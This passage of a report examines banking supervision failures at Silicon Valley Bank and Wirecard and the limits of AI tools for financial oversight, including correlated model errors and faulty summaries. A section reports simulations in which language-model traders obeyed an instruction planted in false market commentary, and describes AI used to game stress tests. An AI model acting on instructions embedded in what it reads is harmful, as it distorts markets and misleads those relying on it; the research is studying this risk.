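Past ratings also influenced where examiners looked. Fed supervisors concentrate on areas with poor ratings, so years of satisfactory scores for market risk made a thorough review seem less urgent. Without such a review, little could change the score. The large-bank team that took over in 2021 discussed an interest rate examination for 2022 but deferred it to 2023 to make room for work on governance and liquidity.

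The clearest misjudgement came on 17 August 2022, when the supervisors' ratings letter described the bank's liquidity buffer as sufficient. Supervisors had criticised the bank's liquidity stress test as too mild in November 2021, and by July 2022 its replacement showed that the bank had too few assets it could quickly turn into cash. The gap over a 30-day horizon reached about $18 billion by the end of August, but supervisors and managers called it an "operational shortfall". In October the bank changed assumptions in the new test, which cut its modelled needs by about $13 billion without adding any cash. Supervisors knew about the change and planned to assess it in 2023.

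A tool that retrieves old findings could have placed the 2019 warning about volatile deposits and the 2021 criticism of the stress test next to the draft of the August letter. A comparison with peers would also have helped, because the share of the bank's assets in bonds it intended to hold to maturity was almost six times that of similar banks. Neither retrieval nor peer comparison corrects an assumption built into the measures. A model that counts bonds and cash as strengths would have made the same error as the examiners.

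### Why action came late

The new team was already considering a "deficient" rating for governance in October and November 2021. It held back, with the agreement of staff at the Fed's Board in Washington, because colleagues had rated the bank satisfactory months earlier. The team spent the first half of 2022 gathering more evidence, and the bank received the downgrade in August.

Supervisors then began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that commits a bank to fixing its problems. The draft had to pass through the San Francisco Fed, the Board's supervisors and lawyers, and the state agency. It was still unfinished when the bank failed almost seven months later.

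Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that in the preceding years they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although no formal policy required either. In 2021 they dropped another planned agreement, about the bank's technology, because they believed policymakers would not pursue it. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* also blames an approach in which supervisors emphasised consensus and kept gathering evidence while the bank deteriorated.

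The Fed's inspector general had found the same pattern in 2011 in a review of 35 bank failures. Many examiners had identified the main risks but had not acted in time to make the banks deal with them.

The Federal Reserve suggests that supervisors could systematically give more prominence to serious findings that stay open for a long time. Software could do this by alerting senior staff when a finding passes a certain age, or when the bank's condition worsens while the finding is open. With 31 open findings, the software would also have to rank them, because otherwise the alerts about liquidity would be mixed in with twice as many about technology.

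Such prompts work best when supervisors might forget a problem, but nobody had forgotten Silicon Valley Bank. Supervisors met its managers regularly to check their progress in fixing its problems. An alert to the Board's staff would have reached people who had already helped decide to postpone the downgrade. A prompt can't give an examiner more legal power or make a superior willing to act.

### Would better detection have saved the bank?

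The Fed's surveillance staff, who screen data on many banks at once, had flagged this bank repeatedly. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, another chapter of the April review, lists a report from late 2021 that noted the bank had breached interest rate limits. The bank failed the San Francisco Fed's quarterly earnings screen from the start of 2022 and its liquidity screen from the end of that year. In June 2022 a special report listed it among the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to capital.

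In the same month, surveillance staff put the bank's holding company on a watch list and warned that a downgrade was likely. A downgrade followed in August, but for weak governance. The August letter even listed the bank's large holdings of cash and bonds as a mitigating factor. The Fed's reviewers concluded that staff had identified, analysed and escalated the relevant risks, but that it was unclear how this work had informed supervision.

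Supervisors underestimated how fast depositors could leave. The bank's own stress test assumed that much of the outflow would come only after the first month. In early 2023 supervisors examined what would happen if it came sooner, and their worst case added $27 billion of withdrawals over 30 days. Customers asked to withdraw $42 billion in one day. More detailed data on who the depositors were and how closely their fortunes were linked might have produced a higher estimate. An early-warning model trained on past failures probably would not have, because no large bank had lost deposits that fast before.

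A warning also has to come while the bank can still afford to act on it. The bank had bought most of its bonds by the end of 2021. After rates rose, selling them meant taking the loss that later frightened depositors. The best time to intervene was therefore before 2022. Examiners already knew about the breached limits then but gave them little weight.

There is therefore little reason to think that better detection would have saved the bank. A realistic estimate of a run might have changed the judgement of August 2022, but supervisors would still have had to act on it. Stronger action might also have failed. ABA Banking Journal's *Post-mortem reports on bank failures highlight supervisory missteps, call for changes* (2023) quotes the April review's concession that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure".

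### When waiting is reasonable

The warnings that mattered are easy to identify after a failure, but in autumn 2021 the bank was profitable, rates were low, and the examiners' colleagues had recently found it sound. Examiners who downgrade every bank that worries them will raise many false alarms, and a downgraded bank is entitled to ask for reasons. The Federal Reserve's reviewers wanted more decisive supervision, but they accepted that judgements must be fair, evidence-based and consistent, and that more forceful oversight may add burdens or hinder lending.

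Intervention can also cause the failure it is meant to prevent. Depositors ran from Silicon Valley Bank after it announced a loss and a plan to raise capital, which a strict supervisor might have demanded. If the Fed had forced the same announcement six months earlier, it might have hastened the run instead of preventing it.

This is a good argument for care with public measures, but it is weaker for private ones. Examination ratings are confidential, and supervisors could have told the bank's directors that they doubted its liquidity without telling its depositors. Yet in January and February 2023 they raised concerns only about how the bank managed liquidity risk, not about how much liquidity it had. The reasons staff gave for the earlier delays concerned proof and procedure, not the danger of a run. A prompt about an old finding could allow for justified waiting by requiring supervisors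 to record why they are waiting and what new evidence would change their minds.

### The outside warnings about Wirecard

Most of the warnings about Silicon Valley Bank came from the Fed's own staff, whereas those about Wirecard, a German payments company, came from journalists and whistle-blowers. On 22 June 2020 Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing. At the time, two bodies checked company accounts in Germany. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP) examined them first. BaFin, the federal financial supervisor, could request an examination, or take one over if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work.

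Whistle-blowers and the press made allegations about Wirecard while FREP was examining the company's 2014 accounts. ESMA, the European Union's securities markets authority, found in its *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) that FREP should have looked into them more thoroughly and with more scepticism.

Further reports appeared in the international press, but FREP did not select Wirecard for examination between 2016 and 2018, and BaFin did not ask it to. Under FREP's selection method, a concrete sign of false accounting led to an examination, while a vaguer concern put the company in a pool with a higher chance of selection. FREP treated the press allegations as neither. ESMA considered the method sound but disagreed with how FREP had judged the evidence.

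In early 2019 the press questioned whether revenue from Wirecard's third-party acquiring business, in which partner firms processed payments for Wirecard, existed. BaFin had requested an examination of the company's 2018 half-year accounts, but FREP and BaFin extended it to this business only in October 2019, so it left out the central allegation for months. BETTER FINANCE (2020), a group representing investors, complained that BaFin's only apparent response to the *Financial Times* investigation was legal action against the newspaper, but this complaint overlooks the accounting examination.

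Part of the problem was that the right people did not see the warnings. BaFin's accounting team did not know about some relevant articles, even when Wirecard's share price had dropped sharply after publication, and it learned of some complaints late. Hiring more analysts would not necessarily have fixed this, since ESMA judged both bodies' resources adequate and their staff highly skilled.

An AI tool could have collected every article and complaint about Wirecard, matched them to falls in its share price and sent them to the accounting team. It could also have shown that separate sources kept making similar allegations, a pattern supervisors can easily overlook when each complaint arrives separately and seems weak.

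It could not have established whether the money was in the escrow accounts. Someone had to ask the banks or trustees, and ESMA doubted that FREP and BaFin had the powers they needed to get information from auditors and others. Confidentiality rules also restricted what they could tell each other, and each misunderstood what the other could do about fraud. ESMA's reviewers tried to set aside what they had learned from the collapse and still concluded that the press allegations had justified an examination. There was a reasonable case for caution, since such allegations can be wrong and some people profit when a share price falls.

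### When the rating depends on the examiner

Silicon Valley Bank and Wirecard are well documented because they failed, but neither case can show whether another examiner would have judged differently. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) tests this in the United States, where state-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor. Comparing banks under different supervisors would normally be misleading, because banks choose their charter, and a risky bank may choose the supervisor it expects to be lenient.

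The ideal way to compare state and federal examiners would be to have both rate the same bank on the same day, and US law provides something close. Under the Riegle Act of 1994 and later rules, the two supervisors take turns examining the same bank every 12 or 18 months. The schedule does not depend on the bank's condition, so over many banks and many turns, both kinds of examiner should see equally healthy banks. Comparing each bank only with itself also removes lasting differences between banks. If federal examiners still give the same banks worse ratings, the difference must come from the supervisors.

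Federal examiners downgraded state-chartered banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, which describes a sample of examinations of banks with less than $10 billion in assets between 1996 and 2010. State examiners then partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. The gap between federal and state examiners was widest for management, the most subjective component of the rating. The true gap may be larger, since banks seemed to tidy their books before a federal visit.

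Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were more lenient where they had fewer resources and, above all, where local unemployment was high. They found no evidence that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of getting jobs there later.

States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures. This evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of inconsistency, because the calendar does not determine which state a bank is in, and lenient states may differ from strict ones in other ways. The 2013 version of the paper states that inconsistency makes regulation less effective, while the published version, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), says only that it may.

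Rotation between agencies shows how agencies differ, but not how individual examiners do. *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) used the rotation of lead examiners to measure differences between individuals. It predicted each rating from the bank's observable characteristics and checked whether some examiners were consistently tougher or milder than predicted. It estimated that, at each examination, a healthy bank that deserved a 2 had a 4.2% chance of getting a 3 or worse and a 5% chance of getting a 1 just because of who examined it.

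Such errors do not cancel out, because one bank gets needless restrictions and another escapes scrutiny. When a tougher examiner gave a bank a rating one point worse for reasons unrelated to its health, the bank's capital rose by 24% of the typical level within a year and its loan growth fell sharply. Much of the disagreement came from how examiners combined the component ratings. On average, they gave management quality about half the total weight, and they differed in how much weight they gave the rest.

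A tool could correct part of this by giving examiners a consistent benchmark that shows how colleagues rated banks with similar figures and how much weight they gave each component. An examiner who departed from the usual pattern would then have to explain why. The benchmark would also reveal whether a state agency became more lenient whenever unemployment rose, though it would not remove the agency's reason for leniency. A benchmark trained on past ratings would reproduce any error that most examiners shared.

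A departure from the benchmark is not always an error, since it may rest on soft information. *Weighted Noise*, a revised version of the study, recommends moderate limits on how much weight examiners give to subjective judgements, and finds that such limits improve predictions. Strict limits could prevent downgrades like Silicon Valley Bank's. Examiners cut its overall rating to 3 in August 2022, although they had rated every component except management at 2.

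## What do AI monitoring tools miss?

AI tools could correct some of examiners' errors, but they also make their own. They learn from records, so they do worst where records are scarce, scattered, out of date or shaped by the supervised firm. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023, revised June 2024), Danielsson and Uthemann argue that these weaknesses matter far more in a financial crisis than in the routine supervision of single firms. They reason from how crises unfold and how algorithms learn, and do not test any tool.

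### Few crises, and data in separate hands

A model that predicts financial crises needs past crises to learn from. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a database in which a typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, suffers a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. With 43 years of data on all 38 members, a model would have about 38 crisis years, many of them from the 2008 crisis. More data on ordinary days doesn't help much. Danielsson (2025) points out in *AI and financial stability* that such data describe the middle of the range of outcomes, while crises lie at the extremes.

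Crises also differ in their details, even though they share basic causes such as heavy borrowing and a rush for safe assets once people stop trusting each other. The 2008 crisis spread through risky US mortgages that banks had packaged into structured credit products, and Danielsson and Uthemann argue that authorities learned only afterwards that they needed to watch data on these products. A tool that watched everything would have raised a huge number of alarms, most of them false. Authorities also tend to act on the dangers they recognise, so the crises that still happen usually start in areas nobody was watching.

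Analysts have the same problem, since most of them have worked through one or two crises at most. In a later brief, *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) conclude that AI has no intrinsic advantage over human macroprudential supervisors, which is a claim of parity rather than human superiority. Analysts can add causal reasoning that needs few past cases. In 2006, for example, someone who understood that lenders check borrowers less carefully when they plan to sell the loans had a reason to worry, though few supervisors acted on it.

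Some of the relevant data exist but are split among different authorities. In 2008 nobody had an overview of the market for structured credit, and the law prevented authorities from combining much of the data they held. For the property lender in the earlier examples, a banking supervisor might see its loans, an insurance supervisor the insurers that bought its bonds, and a securities regulator the funds that lend to the same developers. A tool using only one authority's data could rate the danger as modest. An analyst would see no more in those data but could call a colleague at another authority, as far as confidentiality rules allow.

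Danielsson and Uthemann propose federated learning as a remedy. Each authority trains a model on its own computers and shares only the model's weights, the numbers it has learned. The authorities then combine these weights into a common model. Danielsson and Uthemann consider weights much less sensitive than the data behind them, but neural networks can memorise individual records, so authorities would have to test whether the weights reveal any before sharing them. In its simplest form, the method also teaches the common model only the patterns that each authority can see in its own data, so it does not connect the lender's loans in one database to the funds' loans in another.

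### Firms that adapt to what supervisors measure

Suppose an early-warning model finds that banks with more than 30% of their loans in property fail more often, and the authority starts inspecting every bank above that threshold. A property lender above the threshold then cuts its share to 29% by moving loans into a fund that it finances, which improves its score without reducing its risk. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once an authority uses it for control. The pattern breaks down because it reflected how banks behaved under the old rules, and they behave differently under new ones. This argument is known as the Lucas critique, after the economist Robert Lucas.

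Banks made themselves look safer than they were long before AI. Danielsson and Uthemann note that before 2008, the capital reported by banks that later failed showed no sign of trouble. Silicon Valley Bank reduced its modelled liquidity needs by changing the assumptions in its stress test. AI could make such manoeuvres easier to find. The 2025 brief describes how a bank could use AI to find forms of borrowing, perhaps through derivatives, that carry the same risk but count for less under the leverage ratio, a rule that limits borrowing relative to capital. In his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Danielsson adds that AI could adjust a portfolio to pass a stress test without changing the underlying risk. Most of this would be legal. These works do not measure how often it happens.

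The 2024 paper treats adaptation mainly as a problem for macroprudential supervision, because a supervisor's AI can easily learn the rules for single firms, which are clear and change slowly. In the later slides, from 2026, Danielsson describes the same fixed rules as an unusually good target for a bank's AI to optimise against. AI may therefore be less suited to routine supervision than the paper suggests, at least where a bank gains from looking safer than it is.

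A tool can learn about adaptation if its training data include it. Danielsson and Uthemann draw on the economist Christopher Sims, who argued that a purely statistical model can predict responses to a policy change if the data contain similar changes. A model trained on banks' responses to many new thresholds might predict that the property lender will stop at 29%. It would have less relevant data if the rule had no precedent. An examiner can instead ask who bears the losses if the fund's loans go bad, but an examiner who looks only at the ratio will be misled just as the model was.

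New products and practices cause a similar problem, even when no one intends to mislead. In an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) warn that authorities build their risk dashboards around past practice, and so may miss risks that AI creates. For example, the liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of outflows under stress. If companies and banks let AI move their cash, the money could leave much faster while the reported ratio stayed the same. An analyst who hears about the new software from a bank's treasurer may see the danger before it appears in any data. But the analyst has to ask, and even regular contact may not be enough. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors talked to its managers regularly and still badly underestimated the speed of a run.

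### Risk that firms create by reacting to one another

Financial firms can also create risk by reacting to each other. Danielsson and Uthemann call this endogenous risk, in contrast to the exogenous risk that statisticians estimate from past prices. In the stock market crash of October 1987, trading programs sold shares because prices were falling, which made prices fall further and set off more selling. Each program could look sensible by itself, but the danger came from many investors using similar programs at once, and statisticians could not estimate its size from prices in calmer times.

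Danielsson and Uthemann describe banks as maximising profit on 999 days out of 1,000 and trying only to survive on the remaining day, when there is a crisis. A tool that learns from the 999 ordinary days has little information about how banks behave in a crisis. Neither the tool nor anyone else has data on how future ministers and central bankers will respond. Analysts can ask banks what they would sell first in a crisis and notice if a dozen of them name the same bonds, but the banks may not know what they would sell until the crisis comes.

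Recent simulations suggest that AI traders could make this problem harder to see. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) had language models trade one asset whose true value changed twice in 100 rounds. Prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced traders who placed random orders. The researchers then showed every model the same false commentary, which claimed that the stated value was 25–30% too high and told the models to trade on a lower figure. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between the price and the true value rose to five to seven times the baseline.

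This was a harsh test, because the commentary included an instruction and the models followed it. But a supervisor who had data only from the first experiment would have concluded that the models made the market safer. The type of AI matters too. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared two types in simulations. Algorithms that learned by trial and error coordinated closely but were prone to behaviour resembling a bank run. Language models were less prone to it, but their behaviour was varied and unpredictable. A bank's quarterly figures don't reveal which type it uses, so the authority has to ask the bank.

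### Six criteria for where AI fits

Danielsson and Uthemann turn these arguments into six criteria for judging whether AI suits a task:

- **Data:** are there enough past cases to learn from?
- **Mutability:** do the rules stay fixed, or does the authority change them in response to events?
- **Objectives:** can the authority state clearly what it wants the AI to achieve?
- **Authority:** could one official take the decision, or do several bodies have to agree?
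- **Responsibility:** is it clear which people answer for misconduct or damage?
- **Consequences:** how much harm does a mistake do?

They then rate seven groups of tasks:

| Task | Data | Mutability | Objectives | Authority | Responsibility | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, compliance, consumer protection | Ample | Very low | Clear | Single | Mostly clear | Small |
| Risk management at single firms, routine forecasting | Ample | Very low | Mostly clear | Single | Clear | Moderate |
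| Crime and terrorism | Limited | Very low | Mostly clear | Multiple | Moderate | Moderate |
| Attacks by nation states | Limited | Full | Complex | Multiple, international | Moderate | Very severe |
| Resolving a small bank's failure | Limited | Partial | Clear | Mostly single | Mostly clear | Moderate |
| Resolving a large bank's failure, severe market turmoil | Rare | Full | Complex | Multiple | Often unclear | Severe |
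| Global systemic crisis | Very rare or absent | Full | Complex, conflicting | Multiple, international | Unclear even afterwards | Very severe |

Compliance checks follow a written rule and have thousands of precedents, and officials can usually reverse a mistake. But when Credit Suisse was close to failure in 2023, the Swiss authorities resorted to emergency law, so a tool trained on the existing rules would have ruled out part of the eventual solution. In a crisis, ministers, central bankers and supervisors also share confidential knowledge, much of it for the first time. Danielsson and Uthemann call this danger wrong-way risk: people come to trust AI on routine tasks, but its advice is least reliable when the stakes are highest.

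The ratings are the two economists' own judgements, and the second row is too favourable to AI. Authorities have ample data on how banks operate but far less on how they fail. A tool can learn what a normal quarterly return looks like from thousands of examples, but it may have only a few dozen failures to show what precedes distress. A mistake about a single firm can also cause more than moderate harm, as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank showed.

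### What newer models have changed

Some of the paper's claims about AI are out of date. In 2024 Danielsson and Uthemann wrote that AI merely matched patterns and was poor at extrapolation, interpretation and nuance. Current language models reason through unfamiliar problems much better than the GPT-4 generation they had in mind, and the best AI forecasters now perform about as well as outstanding human forecasters. Language models have also learned from written accounts of many crises, so they have more to draw on than a table of figures covering 38 crisis years.

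It is hard to tell how much language models help, because their training data includes accounts of how past crises ended. Danielsson and Uthemann illustrate the difficulty with EURISKO, a 1980s program that won a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships. ChatGPT gave a sensible answer when they asked whether admirals may do this, but the story is famous and was probably in its training data. Similarly, a model that can explain the warning signs of the 2008 crisis today might not have detected them in 2006. An authority could settle this only by recording forecasts before the outcomes are known, which would take decades because crises are rare.

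In his August 2026 slides, Danielsson still holds that AI has no inherent advantage in preventing crises, even with all the literature and data. Better reasoning helps an authority use the data it has, but it cannot supply data that nobody collected or reveal what a bank will do in a situation the bank has never faced.

Germany's central bank has to check whether securities qualify as collateral, which means searching long prospectuses that may mix German and English. According to *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026), an earlier tool needed people to label many examples by hand and struggled with scanning errors and unfamiliar financial wording. The study uses large language models instead to get around these limits.

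### When a bank and its supervisor use the same model

Suppose the property lender values its collateral with an AI engine that overrates half-finished office buildings. The lender's accounts will show healthy loans. A supervisor that runs the same engine over the loan files will get the same values and find nothing wrong. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that with a single engine, mistakes that would once have affected one firm become systemic.

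They expect banks and authorities to buy from the same few vendors, because almost none can afford to build a leading model. Danielsson also sees concentration in financial data, which Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P dominate, so two different models may still use the same figures. Authorities could run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers, but Danielsson argues that developers train these on much the same data as the leading commercial models. The only authority he names as an exception is the Bank of Korea, which runs its own platform on a domestic model.

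Supervisors can add to the concentration themselves. An article on interest.co.nz notes that rules which implicitly favour a few approved AI providers could lead more firms to depend on the same ones. Each bank's choice of provider would be safer, but the banks would become more alike.

The danger that a supervisor will miss a bank's error because both use the same AI engine is mostly a prediction so far. Danielsson and Uthemann cite no such case, and few authorities have fully deployed AI in their core tasks. As a precaution, Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that authorities use different engines from the firms they supervise and consult several vendors on important questions of stability. Since an authority must know what the banks use to do this, the essay for the Systemic Risk Centre suggests recording which engines each division of a bank runs, where it got them and how their developers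 trained them.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using engines from different vendors helps catch errors only if the engines make mistakes on different cases. Most of the evidence concerns language models answering general questions, and it is discouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do this more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer in more than 99% of the cases where both were wrong.

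In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied how often two models accept the same false claim. They tested 15 open-weight models, reading each model's judgements from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families, such as those of different developers, lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But cross-family pairs still accepted 8.9% of false claims together, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second method of reading the judgements, the cross-family pairs did slightly worse.

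The reason is that shared mistakes depend on how often each model errs as well as on how their errors are related. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Suppose one engine checks 1,000 loans on which the property lender has recognised too little loss, and wrongly passes 20% of them. The table shows how many of those 200 loans a second engine would also pass. For a second run of the same model, the table uses a correlation of 0.68 from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), which found that ten copies of one model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.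 The tasks in the two studies differ, so the numbers are only illustrative.

| Second engine | Its error rate | Correlation | Bad loans both engines pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, run again | 20% | 0.68 | 149 |
| Another model from the same family | 20% | 0.36 | 98 |
| Model from a different family | 20% | 0.26 | 82 |
| Less accurate model from a different family | 25% | 0.26 | 95 |
| Engine with unrelated errors | 20% | 0 | 40 |

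An authority should use a different model from the bank's, which brings most of the gain from model diversity. Choosing one from a different model family helps a little more, but a small loss of accuracy can cancel that extra benefit, so the authority should not accept a much weaker model just because it comes from another vendor.

Adding more vendors brings diminishing returns. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models provided about as much independent information as two independent ones would. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems, and every model failed on the same 5.2% of them. A standard statistical model that used only the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on about 2%. An authority that compares its tools two at a time could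 therefore underestimate how often they all fail together. However, Chen's estimate is based on only 17 problems.

Better models may also become more alike. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and compared their behaviour after accounting for the gap between price and true value. Pairs of more capable models behaved more similarly, which agrees with the 2025 study of shared errors. Sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference, but with only 21 pairs, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. As banks and authorities upgrade, their models will probably make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may be common to all.

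A second engine can still be useful despite these results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, because models that failed usually chose the same wrong answer. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The vote discarded correct answers given by only a minority of models. An analyst who looked into the disagreements might have recovered some of them.

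Drawing on different information could make two judgements more independent than using different vendors does. Authorities hold confidential data that banks' engines lack, and an examiner can visit a half-finished office building and see that work has stopped. Even so, an analyst and a model may share some biases, because language models learn from human writing. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that three older models tended to misjudge the same subjects that human forecasters had misjudged before ChatGPT appeared. This is weak evidence, because the comparison covered only five subject areas.

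### Inventions and omissions in summaries

A language model that summarises the property lender's annual report can leave things out or make things up. It can get figures wrong, and it can also describe trends and comparisons that the source doesn't support, which *Fin-RATE* (2026) lists among the errors models make on US company filings. The frequency of invented content depends on the system. *K-FinHallu* (2026) describes a field test of a Korean financial question-answering service in which assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 answers as faulty in some way. Experts examined 434 of these and found invented or unsupported content in 224, which implies a rate of about 22% for all answers. These errors occurred even though the service looked up documents before it answered.

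Training a model specially for finance may not stop it from inventing numbers. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared a general model with two versions that had further training on financial text, and both versions invented more numbers than the original.

Analysts can catch an invented figure by looking it up, but calculated figures are harder to check. *FinGround* (2026) describes a four-week trial in which 24 financial analysts used a tool that checks AI answers against company filings. The analysts reported 27 invented claims that the tool had missed, and just over half involved calculations. If a summary gives the property lender's ratio of overdue loans to capital, the ratio may be wrong even if both inputs are correct, so an analyst has to recalculate it. The tool's recorded miss rate of 3.8% includes only the misses that analysts noticed, so the true rate was probably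 higher.

Omissions are even harder to find, because missing information leaves nothing in the summary to inspect (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026, *COVERAGE-TRACE*). Suppose the property lender writes that its provisions are adequate as long as office prices stop falling. A summary that says only that provisions are adequate contains no invented fact, but it omits the condition, which is what a supervisor most needs to know. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists such dropped qualifiers among ten types of error in summaries of financial texts.

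Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measured how much these losses matter. They had language models summarise 300 management discussions from the quarterly filings of large US companies to about 4% of their original length. Two other models then judged each company's outlook as good, neutral or bad, once from the full text and once from the summary. When the summarising models were given a simple instruction to summarise, the judgement changed for 31.5% of the documents, compared with 7.0% when the judging models read the full text a second time.

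Much of what the summaries left out was context. Caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. Lee and colleagues then added the missing context back to the summaries that had changed the judgement. This restored the original judgement in 37% of cases, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of other facts. Telling the model to preserve caveats and comparisons reduced the share of changed judgements from 31.5% to 21.2%. Having an AI agent check two models' summaries against the source and choose the better one reduced the share only a little further, to 19.5%.

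The judgement also depended on which model wrote the summary. Some models made it more optimistic and others more pessimistic, and summaries from two different models led to different judgements on about a quarter of the documents. An authority that uses one model to summarise every bank's reports could therefore bias its view of the whole sector, even if no single summary looked wrong.

These figures may not apply directly to supervision. The study tested judgements of investment outlook instead of soundness, used models as the readers, and used small, cheap models to write the summaries. Longer summaries shifted the judgements less, but still shifted them. The study did not compare the models with people, who also drop caveats when they condense a long report. An analyst who knows the property lender may notice that a summary omits loans due for refinancing next year, but one who has read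 only the summary is no more likely to notice than the model that wrote it.

Medicine has the same problem, and researchers there have tried to automate that kind of knowledge. Lin and Welch (2026) report in *OmitEHR* that omissions are now the most common failure that evaluations find in AI summaries of patient records. Their tool learns from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used, predicts which sentences a clinician would have kept, and flags any the AI left out. An authority could train a similar tool on its analysts' old summaries, but the tool would also learn their blind spots. If the analysts rarely mentioned how many of a bank's depositors came from one industry, the tool would not flag a summary that left this out.

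## Do examiners and models together predict bank trouble better?

Researchers can use US records to test whether examiners and models predict bank trouble better together than alone, because US supervisors have rated thousands of banks over several decades and hundreds of those banks have failed.

Most researchers who ran such tests used a formula to combine examiners' ratings with banks' accounts, long after the outcomes were known. Their results can show that the two sources contain different information, but not that examiners judge better when they can see a model's score. Most of the models are also simple statistical ones that use a few financial ratios, so the results may understate what current AI could get from the same accounts.

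### How quickly a rating goes stale

*A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (Cole and Gunther, 1995) tested how long an examination rating stays useful. The paper compared ratings with forecasts from a statistical model that used seven ratios from banks' quarterly accounts: one for capital, one for earnings, two for liquidity and three for bad or doubtful assets, such as loans at least 90 days overdue. Cole and Gunther fitted the model to bank failures between April 1986 and March 1988, then applied it to accounts from the end of 1987.

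They then ranked 9,880 banks from worst to best, once by the model and once by the latest rating on file. Between April 1988 and March 1990, 244 of these banks failed. The table shows the share of failures that fell in the worst-ranked tenth of each list, first for banks with fresh ratings and then for wider groups. Picking a tenth of the banks at random would catch 10% of the failures.

| Date of the accounts behind the rating | Banks | Failures caught by rating | Failures caught by model |
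|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Third or fourth quarter | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Second to fourth quarter | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Any quarter of 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| Any date | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| 1986 or earlier only | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

Ratings up to two quarters old did about as well as the model, and older ones did much worse. The model's main advantage was that it had new figures for every bank every quarter. Examiners' choices about which banks to visit may also explain part of the gap. If they visited weak banks more often, a failing bank with an old rating was usually one they had considered sound.

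Many US banks went several years without an examination in the late 1980s. A 1991 law introduced the 12- or 18-month cycle described earlier. A rating on a 12-month cycle is still more than two quarters old half the time, and a rating on an 18-month cycle is that old two-thirds of the time.

The comparison also favors the model more than it appears to, because examiners make banks write down bad loans, and the corrected figures then go into the accounts that the model uses. Cole and Gunther were surprised that fresh ratings did not beat the model by more, and gave this feedback as a reason. If an authority stopped sending examiners, its model's predictions would probably get worse.

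### How to test for added information

A race between a rating and a model shows which is more accurate, but the loser may still contain something the winner lacks. To find out, researchers put both into one equation. A simple version is

log-odds of failure = *a* + *b* × model score + *c* × rating

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of failing divided by the chance of surviving. Suppose a model gives the property lender and another bank the same score, but examiners have rated the lender 4 and the other bank 2. If banks like the lender fail more often than banks like the other one, *c* is above zero and the rating adds information to the score. If *b* is above zero, the score adds information to the rating. A coefficient near zero means that the other source already covers what this one has to offer.

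The equation also has to predict later cases that the researchers did not use to fit it, because adding a variable almost always improves the fit to past data. The answer depends on the quality of the model, because a crude model misses information in the accounts that an examiner can pick up. A rating might therefore improve a seven-ratio model but add nothing to a better one.

Wheelock and Wilson (2005), in *The Contribution of On-Site Examination Ratings to an Empirical Model*, applied this idea to a model of how long banks survive. The overall rating and some of its components helped to explain failure. A downgrade raised the risk of failure more when the bank was already weak. A step from 4 to 5 should therefore count for more than a step from 1 to 2, but the simple equation above treats all steps alike.

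### Ratings and accounts from 2000 to 2023

Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, made a much larger comparison using confidential ratings of US commercial banks from 2000 to 2023. About 550 of roughly 10,000 banks failed in that period. The model they compared with the ratings used income relative to assets, reliance on time deposits (a relatively expensive source of funding) and loan growth over the previous three years. For each year's forecasts, the researchers fitted the model only to earlier data.

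They scored the forecasts in two ways. The first, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen failing bank gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen surviving one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The second covers only the highest risk scores. It is the share of flags that are right when the threshold is set so high that the forecast catches just a tenth of the failing cases.

| Bank fails | Measure | Rating alone | Accounts alone | Both |
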